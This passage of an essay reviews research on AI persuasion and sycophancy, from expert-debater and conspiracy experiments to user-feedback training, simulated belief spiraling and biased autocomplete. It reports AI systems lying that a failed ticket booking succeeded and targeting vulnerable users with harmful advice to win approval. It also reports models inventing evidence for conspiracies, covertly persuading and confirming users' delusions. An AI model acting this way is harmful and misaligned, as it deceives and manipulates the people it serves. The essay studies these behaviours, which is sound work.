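*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* set a harder test than outperforming an advertisement. It compared AI systems with people who were skilled at persuasion and had a financial incentive to succeed. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

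None of the 56 elite debaters or the canvassers was as persuasive as the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

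| Persuader | Attitude shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of 1 point in persuasiveness could easily be chance. (The last row compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

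In the first experiment, a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. These results fit the idea that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. But the handicap changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so we can't tell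 whether the claims alone made the difference. The researchers also don't know why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Nothing in the comparison suggests that the AI had special insight into people. That's only partly reassuring, because every current assistant can produce many relevant claims in a second, as this AI did. The contest also suited the AI in some respects, since it took place in text between strangers and the debaters couldn't paste in prepared material. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

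In the last experiment, the AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded within months. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

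### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, true conclusions should have an advantage, because there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check in all four experiments rated about 91% of the theories false.

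The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as effective as this version in both directions. There was no control group, so these are before-and-after changes, but earlier studies with the same set-up found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else.

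One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation full of invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims. Most people's beliefs moved much less but followed the same pattern. Corrections immediately after the first conversation left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

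In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in conspiracy belief shrank by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory, or started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the ordinary model's.

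Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.6 points to *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For instance, a model can emphasize suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Even without the instruction, belief rose by more than 10 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

The researchers then tried four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this use, but the other three models did not resist it in early 2026.

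What people believed also differed from what they would say. After a conversation arguing against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations arguing for a theory raised that share by much less, even with the models that had changed belief the most. People may check a claim more carefully when their name is attached to it.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

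In the experiments so far, the researchers set up a conversation about the disputed claim for everyone they tried to persuade. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to daily life. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- A chatbot that, whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, quietly argued against the person's existing view of it.
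- The same kind of chatbot without any such instruction.
- The unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

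Stubbornness among participants is unlikely to explain the small stealth effect, because people from the same pool changed their views much more in one open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

At least two things could explain why the stealth chatbot did so little. The policy may rarely have come up, or it may have come up often and the hidden arguments were feeble. An average effect combines the two:

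average effect = share of people who had the conversation × effect on those who had it

If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation did, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of people had a conversation that included them (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If everyone had one, the hidden arguments had an average effect of only 0.034 per conversation. In the first case, stealth persuasion could become much stronger in a month when everybody is asking about the policy, while in the second it would stay weak.

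Other evidence suggests that concealing a chatbot's aim to persuade weakens its effect but doesn't remove it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people yield less when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, which gives persuaders a reason to hide that aim. But hiding it also limits what the chatbot can do. In the book-choosing experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a model instructed to promote sponsored books got 61% of participants to choose one. When it also had to conceal that aim, the figure dropped to 41%, still twice what random choice would give. These participants were all exposed to the chatbot's influence because they had come to it to choose a book.

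Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The open conversation came at the end of Kalla's experiment, when some of the stealth arguments would have been weeks old. Persuasion by chatbot fades considerably within a month, so the stealth effect may have partly faded by the time it was measured. But fading seems unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

Kalla's inference is sound for the case the experiment covers, in which a general-purpose chatbot secretly argues against each user's existing view of one policy. A survey experiment estimates how a conversation affects the people who have it. Using that estimate as a forecast for a whole electorate assumes that everyone will have the conversation, and Kalla's result shows how wrong that assumption can be.

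The inference is weaker for people who raise the subject themselves. The tenant asked about the rent cap, came back to it several times and wanted help to act, so she is closer to the participants in the survey experiments than to someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and mentions economic policy once in eight weeks. A result about one economic policy also may not carry over to other decisions. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, in an experiment on 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India, the model Gemini 3 Pro had its strongest effects on financial choices and its weakest on health. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries.

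Even a 1 percentage point effect could decide a close election if a chatbot pushed millions of people in the same direction, but this estimate may be too uncertain to support that conclusion. If the three groups were about equal, each had some 1,050 people, and an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero in groups of that size. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but leaves open whether there is a small one.

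### Getting a voter to reply

Political scientists separate persuasion into two steps, since people have to receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That advantage is much smaller than the survey experiments alone would suggest.

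Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried using persuasive chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had an AI agent text voters. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 (1.7%) led to a conversation. Vector Political, a firm that runs such agents for Democrats, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%).

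If one in 25 of Parsi's 400 conversations had changed a vote, as in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, his 23,000 texts would have won him about 16 votes. The true number may be lower, because people who answer a campaign's text are not a random sample of voters, and some probably supported him already.

Of the few people who reply, 10% to 20% stay in the conversation for at least an hour, according to Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector. He is selling the service, so the figure needs independent confirmation. His firm trains its agents in deep canvassing, which was one of the weaker strategies in the British experiments. But those experiments paid people to take part. An agent talking to unpaid strangers may need to listen well to keep them replying before its facts can persuade them.

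Other uses of AI in the midterms also had poor results. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors and backed by more than $187 million, in an election that the Democrats won by a landslide. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked networks on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The election result doesn't show what would have happened without the advertisements, and video differs from conversation. The China-linked networks are more informative, because an operation that almost nobody sees cannot persuade many people, however good its arguments are.

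Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world. This fairly describes the public evidence so far, but it doesn't prove that no such persuasion has occurred, since successful covert operations don't publish their results and few researchers have run field experiments. The problem of reach also applies mainly to outsiders, because a campaign has to find its audience, while the company behind a popular assistant already has one and only has to wait for the subject to come up.

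### Learning or manipulation?

If chatbots persuade by supplying facts, they may be persuading rationally, and the people they persuade may simply be learning. A tenant who changes her mind about rent caps after hearing thirty true and relevant claims about them has responded reasonably.

The main reason for doubt is that truth seems to matter little to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who were told more falsehoods were only slightly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

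The finding shows that feeling that you have learned something is poor evidence that you have. The listeners weren't necessarily irrational, because nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and a person who sensibly trusts a knowledgeable source will also believe its errors. Listeners depend on the speaker to be accurate, and therefore on whoever trained and instructed it.

An assistant can also mislead by choosing which points to present, even when every claim is true. Suppose it gives the tenant ten good points in favour of the cap. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely she was to hear ten such points if the cap were a bad idea. An adviser who reports whatever the evidence contains would be unlikely to give ten favourable points and no unfavourable ones unless the cap was a good policy, so she should change her mind a lot. An assistant instructed to support the cap would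 have found ten favourable points either way, so she can infer almost nothing from their number about whether the cap is a good idea. She can still learn from the individual facts and from how strong the best of them are.

In the political experiments, the researchers chose the chatbot's side in advance, so listeners heard whatever supported it. If the tenant knows that her assistant argues this way, she can discount its one-sidedness as she would a lawyer's or a campaigner's. If she thinks it is a neutral adviser, she will change her beliefs too much, even if she believes nothing false. On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation because the selection is concealed. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes the same worry about the voter experiments, that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

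False claims do more damage in one respect, because they leave the tenant wrong about particular facts as well as the overall question. But they are easier to correct. Someone can check the figure for last year's rents and tell her it's wrong, and in the conspiracy experiments this kind of rebuttal was enough to undo the effect. Selected truths contain no error to point out, so a correction has to supply what the assistant left out.

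An instruction to be accurate therefore protects people better on some topics than on others. It works well against the claim about chemicals from aircraft, because a model that follows it soon runs short of supporting facts. But both sides of the debate over rent caps can cite respectable evidence, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still argue for whichever side its operator prefers.

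## How agreement and feedback strengthen what a user already believes

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had a side to argue. An assistant that has no side can still leave people surer of what they already thought, because it tends to agree with them. Nobody has to plan this. It can come about in five steps:

1. People give better ratings to replies that agree with them.
2. The developer trains the model on ratings, which makes agreement more likely.
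3. A user mentions an opinion, and the reply supports it.
4. The user grows surer, and her next message is more leading. "Would a cap help renters?" becomes "Why do landlords keep lying about the cap?"
5. If the assistant has a memory, it carries her opinion into later conversations.

If the tenant doesn't know that the assistant remembers her view, she may mistake a later answer tailored to that view for an independent second opinion. The studies below cover only single conversations, so they support the first four steps much better than the fifth.

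### Training on users' approval

Developers have traditionally paid people to rate replies, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on this feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Over several rounds, they had it talk with users simulated by other language models, then trained it on those users' approval.

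Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. The model learned to identify these users from clues in their background and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned the highest total approval and made the problem hard to detect, because scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

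Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to catch.

The researchers wrote the simulated users, including the ones who rewarded bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are or whether commercial training has the same effect.

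Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to commercial practice by examining a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and so guides training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, for instance by telling her what to do about a relationship. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model selected the reply it scored highest from larger and larger batches. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement stayed roughly level as the batches grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured such replies.

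This is less alarming than the result with simulated users, likely because Anthropic's preference model took honesty and harmlessness into account, while Williams and colleagues rewarded approval alone. But the preference model did not discourage such replies either, so this training could leave an existing habit of taking over in place, even though it doesn't create one.

### Being told you are right

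Sycophancy is harder to recognize when a user asks about her own behaviour than when an assistant accepts a false claim. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers that she did what was right for her, it flatters her even though it contradicts her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this *social sycophancy* in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

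Researchers gave 11 models more than 11,000 questions and statements, many about personal conflicts. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the material came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with 51% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, so these rates may not apply to current assistants.

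The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an assistant that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those it affirmed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

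People also preferred the affirming assistant, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. This is direct evidence for the first step of the loop. Many participants described the affirming replies as objective or fair, and those who saw the assistant as more objective were influenced more.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism that made people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery that made them surer. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody else judged who was at fault, so some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right. A more specific worry is that affirming replies mentioned the other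 person's point of view less often, which gave users less chance to consider it.

### What five agreements are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much surer a person should become when an assistant agrees with her. The calculation requires knowing how often the assistant would agree if she were right and how often it would agree if she were wrong.

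Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that the rent cap would leave renters better off. She believes that the assistant would agree with her two times in three if she is right and one time in three if she is wrong. Agreement is then twice as likely if she is right, so each agreeing reply has a *likelihood ratio* of 2. She starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Each agreement doubles the odds, and after five they are 48 to 1:

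1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48, and 48 ÷ (48 + 1) ≈ 98%

If she knows that the assistant always agrees, its five replies are no evidence that she is right. It would have agreed either way, so she should stay at 60%.

Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose she gives even odds that the assistant always agrees, and otherwise thinks it as reliable as before. The probability of five agreements is then:

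- if she is right: ½ × 1 + ½ × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.566
- if she is wrong: ½ × 1 + ½ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.502

The ratio is only about 1.13, which takes her from 60% to about 63%. The table follows her belief reply by reply.

| Agreeing replies so far | Confidence in the cap if she trusts every reply | Confidence in the cap if she has doubts | Her probability, if she has doubts, that the assistant always agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
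| 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 86% | 66% | 76% |
| 3 | 92% | 65% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 64% | 89% |
| 5 | 98% | 63% | 93% |

If a user has doubts about the assistant, her confidence in her view on rent caps peaks after it agrees with her twice and then falls, because further agreement is more evidence about the assistant than about rent caps.

The 98% figure also assumes that the five replies are independent, like the opinions of five advisers who haven't spoken to each other. Replies from one model in one conversation aren't independent, because each builds on the ones before it. If the last four only reword the first, all five provide no more evidence than one, and her confidence should stop at 75%. She can therefore become far too confident even if the assistant doesn't flatter her.

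### Ideal reasoners who still go wrong

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation, with no human participants, in which some simulated users became almost certain of something false even though they followed Bayes' rule perfectly. This result is less reassuring than the example, which suggests that a user who knows about sycophancy has little to fear.

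One of their illustrations is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

1. She states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. In some rounds, the chatbot gives whatever reply would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. In the other rounds, it reports one of the two pieces at random. The share of rounds in which it flatters her is its *sycophancy rate*.
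4. She updates her belief, and the next round starts from there.

If a user assumes the chatbot is impartial, each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so twelve more replies on one side than the other are enough to take her from 50% to over 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% sure, at any point in 100 rounds, that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often at a sycophancy rate of just 10%, and in half of all conversations at a rate of 100%. At that rate, the opinion a user happened to voice first decided what she ended up believing.

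The researchers then simulated users who knew how the chatbot chose its replies but not how often it flattered. These users had to work out the sycophancy rate and the truth about vaccines at the same time. Far fewer of them reached the wrong conclusion, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the risk fell because constant flattery is easy to detect. On average, users who faced a very sycophantic chatbot stayed close to the 50% they began with, much as the tenant stays at 60%.

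The results differ mainly because Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flatters only some of the time. The tenant assumes that an assistant either always agrees or judges honestly. After five agreements, she is 63% confident. If the sixth reply disagrees with her, she can rule out that the assistant always agrees, so she treats the five earlier agreements as honest judgments and weighs the one disagreement against them. Her confidence rises to 96%, even if the earlier agreements were flattery. Real assistants do sometimes object, and Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the sycophancy rate of leading models between 50% and 70%.

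The replies also differ in that the tenant gets verdicts, which she can dismiss once she distrusts their source, while the simulated users get evidence, which is harder to dismiss. Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. Users who assumed it was impartial went wrong less often with this chatbot than with one that could invent evidence. Users who knew about sycophancy went wrong more often with the truthful chatbot, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

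Finally, the two calculations measure different things. The tenant's 63% is what she should believe after one particular series of replies, whereas Chandra and colleagues count the users whose belief passes a threshold at any point in a long conversation. That count can rise even when users' beliefs are reasonable on average. They compare this with an economics result about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60 flagged defendants, though only 30 are guilty.

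Chandra and colleagues argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people will be too. This doesn't quite follow, because the simulated users have no source of information except the chatbot, while a real person can ask a doctor or close the app. Someone too stubborn to change her mind would also never spiral, though she would never learn anything either. The simulation does show, more narrowly, that a user who spirals has not necessarily reasoned badly.

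### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments and simulations don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what she did after closing the app, they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could lead to it. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

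| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential (share of conversations) | Signs that it happened (share of conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | The assistant confirms false or doubtful beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

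Anthropic's figure of "roughly 1 in 1,300" is a rate of 0.076%, which would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Rates also differ widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health or society, and fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use.

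When an assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already believed, and less often by making things up. Users often asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the problem grew worse. The third and fourth steps of the loop predict this pattern.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. But they gave far fewer thumbs-ups when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Developers can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not the harm of believing something false, because the user thinks she has learned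 something.

These rates are rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. When they checked the classifier against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of severity. But severe cases of reality distortion are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases it found would be mistakes. The classifier probably also misses some cases, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice never go back to tell it.

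The study covers one assistant, and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next. The ratings come from users who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a less agreeable reply. In the rated sample, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because the assistant changed, its users changed, or different kinds of users left ratings.

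### Reports of delusions

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Journalists have described several such cases as "AI psychosis". Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a group that collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and that the most serious were linked to at least 14 deaths.

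The cases are grave, but they are weak evidence about how often chatbots cause delusions. Some people develop delusions every year for other reasons, and many of them now use chatbots. If this happened to only 1 person in 10,000 each year, a chatbot with a billion users would have 100,000 such users a year, and their transcripts could show it agreeing with delusions that would have developed anyway. But most cases in which a chatbot did cause harm may go unreported. We therefore can't tell from the number or severity of reported cases whether they overstate or understate the problem.

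A transcript can at least show what each side contributed. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, and the philosopher Lucy Osler (2026) discuss false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build together. The Claude study fits this description better than one in which the chatbot plants a delusion in a passive user. In one group of conversations, users began with a suspicion that someone was watching them and offered technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. The assistant declared each one confirmed. By the end, some users had an elaborate theory about intelligence services and organized stalking.

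When a user and an assistant reinforce a belief together, the process can do damage even if the user was already unwell, because an assistant that confirms a suspicion may turn a passing worry into a reason to confront a neighbour. This process also makes warnings less useful. According to Chandra and colleagues, the transcripts show that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. The researchers' model can explain why partial suspicion might not be enough to stop the spiral, but it represents only beliefs and leaves out sleeplessness, isolation, drugs and long hours with the chatbot, any of which may matter more in a particular case.

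### When the system changes what people want

The harms discussed so far are false beliefs and actions that someone regrets. An assistant can also change what a person wants, which makes it unclear what serving her would mean.

Mathematical descriptions of an AI system's task usually include a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they match what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the usual assumption that this rule stays fixed. In its model, a person's reward function can change over time, the system's actions can influence that change, and the same event can score well under one function and badly under another.

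Suppose the tenant wants an assistant that challenges her, and would score one at 8 out of 10. She would give a reassuring assistant only 3. But after a few months of reassurance she comes to like it, finds objections tiresome, and scores the reassuring assistant at 9. There are several ways to decide which assistant serves her better, and each has a serious drawback:

- **What she wants at each moment.** Over a long enough period, reassurance wins, because 9 is more than 8. A system built to satisfy her has a reason to make her easier to satisfy.
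- **What she wanted at the start.** The challenging assistant wins. But the same rule would count against an assistant that taught a person who hated criticism to value it.
- **What she wants at the end.** The system can first create a preference and then take credit for meeting it.
- **What she would have wanted without the system.** This sets the assistant's influence aside, but nobody can observe it, and it gives authority to whatever else would have shaped her, including advertisers.
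- **Only what she approves of both before and after.** This is the safest rule, but it may forbid most useful help, since even a good teacher changes what a student cares about.

The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each one either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also finds that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence, though a given system may or may not learn to exert it.

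Despite this problem, some changes in preferences are less suspect than others, depending on how they came about. The tenant had a reason to stop wanting objections if the ones she heard turned out to be poor, but not if she had stopped hearing any. Her satisfaction score is the same in both cases, so a system that learns only from the score cannot distinguish them.

One proposed remedy is to train assistants on users' later judgments instead of their immediate ratings. This would help with regrets that take time to appear, as when someone sends a message the assistant wrote and wishes the next day that she hadn't. It would help less with false beliefs. In the Claude conversations where users had acted on a distorted view of reality, some had lost money or ended relationships, yet most still believed what the assistant had confirmed. They might have given another positive rating if asked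 again later.

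## What happens to text and opinions when people write with AI

When the tenant has an assistant draft her letter to the council, the letter may misstate her opinion, or her opinion may shift towards what the letter says. Either can happen without the other. If the assistant overstates her case and she stays lukewarm about the cap, she has sent an inaccurate letter but kept her opinion. If she comes to believe every word of a letter she would never have written herself, the letter is accurate, but only because writing it with the assistant changed her mind.

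Researchers survey people after they have written something with AI to see whether their opinions have changed. They also show the text to strangers and ask what its author is like, to check whether it represents the author accurately.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

*Autocomplete* predicts how a sentence will continue and shows the prediction at the cursor, where the writer can accept it with a single key. Email programs and word processors have offered it for years. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether it can change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

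When a participant argued strongly against the view in the first hidden instruction, GPT-3 produced text that agreed with the participant, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. Without it, the model would have tended to reinforce whatever the writer already thought, as in the loop of influence.

Participants who wrote with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view it promoted. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards that view, by 0.22 standard deviations for the assistant favourable to social media and 0.19 for the critical one. Of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

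Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds produced the most slanted posts, but the posts of people who took four to six minutes were slanted as well. The experiment covered one topic, which the researchers chose because few people have entrenched views on it, and they did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) filled several of these gaps with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some were shown phrases of about 24 words that GPT-3.5 suggested in favour of testing, and some read a list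 of the model's arguments before writing without help.

Those who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. Because that scale spans four points, the shift equals roughly 12 points out of 100, about as much as the more effective chatbots achieve by arguing openly. The result is striking for a tool that never addresses the writer, though the comparison is loose because the topics and questions differed.

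In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Participants who received the suggestions moved towards the assistant's positions, while the control group's opinions did not change.

Refusing the suggestions may not protect a writer. About 30% of those offered suggestions accepted none, and according to Dolan their attitudes shifted as well. Williams-Ceci's own wording is more cautious. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average still shifted when the researchers counted them. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants whose views opposed the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions, so people who accept none probably disagree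 with it most, and a real shift among them would be surprising.

Roughly three-quarters of participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. They told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who weren't warned.

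Warnings work better in some other settings, and Williams-Ceci suspects that here they might have to appear beside the biased suggestion. It makes sense that the later warning failed, since writers would need to know how far the bias had shifted their views to correct for it, and most of these writers thought it hadn't shifted them at all.

The experiments measured attitudes only shortly after people wrote, so the shift might fade within weeks, as most of the effect of persuasive chatbots does, or it might build up in someone who uses the same assistant every day. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants strongly biased, while an ordinary assistant's slant would usually be weaker and less consistent.

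### Why writing can move people more than reading

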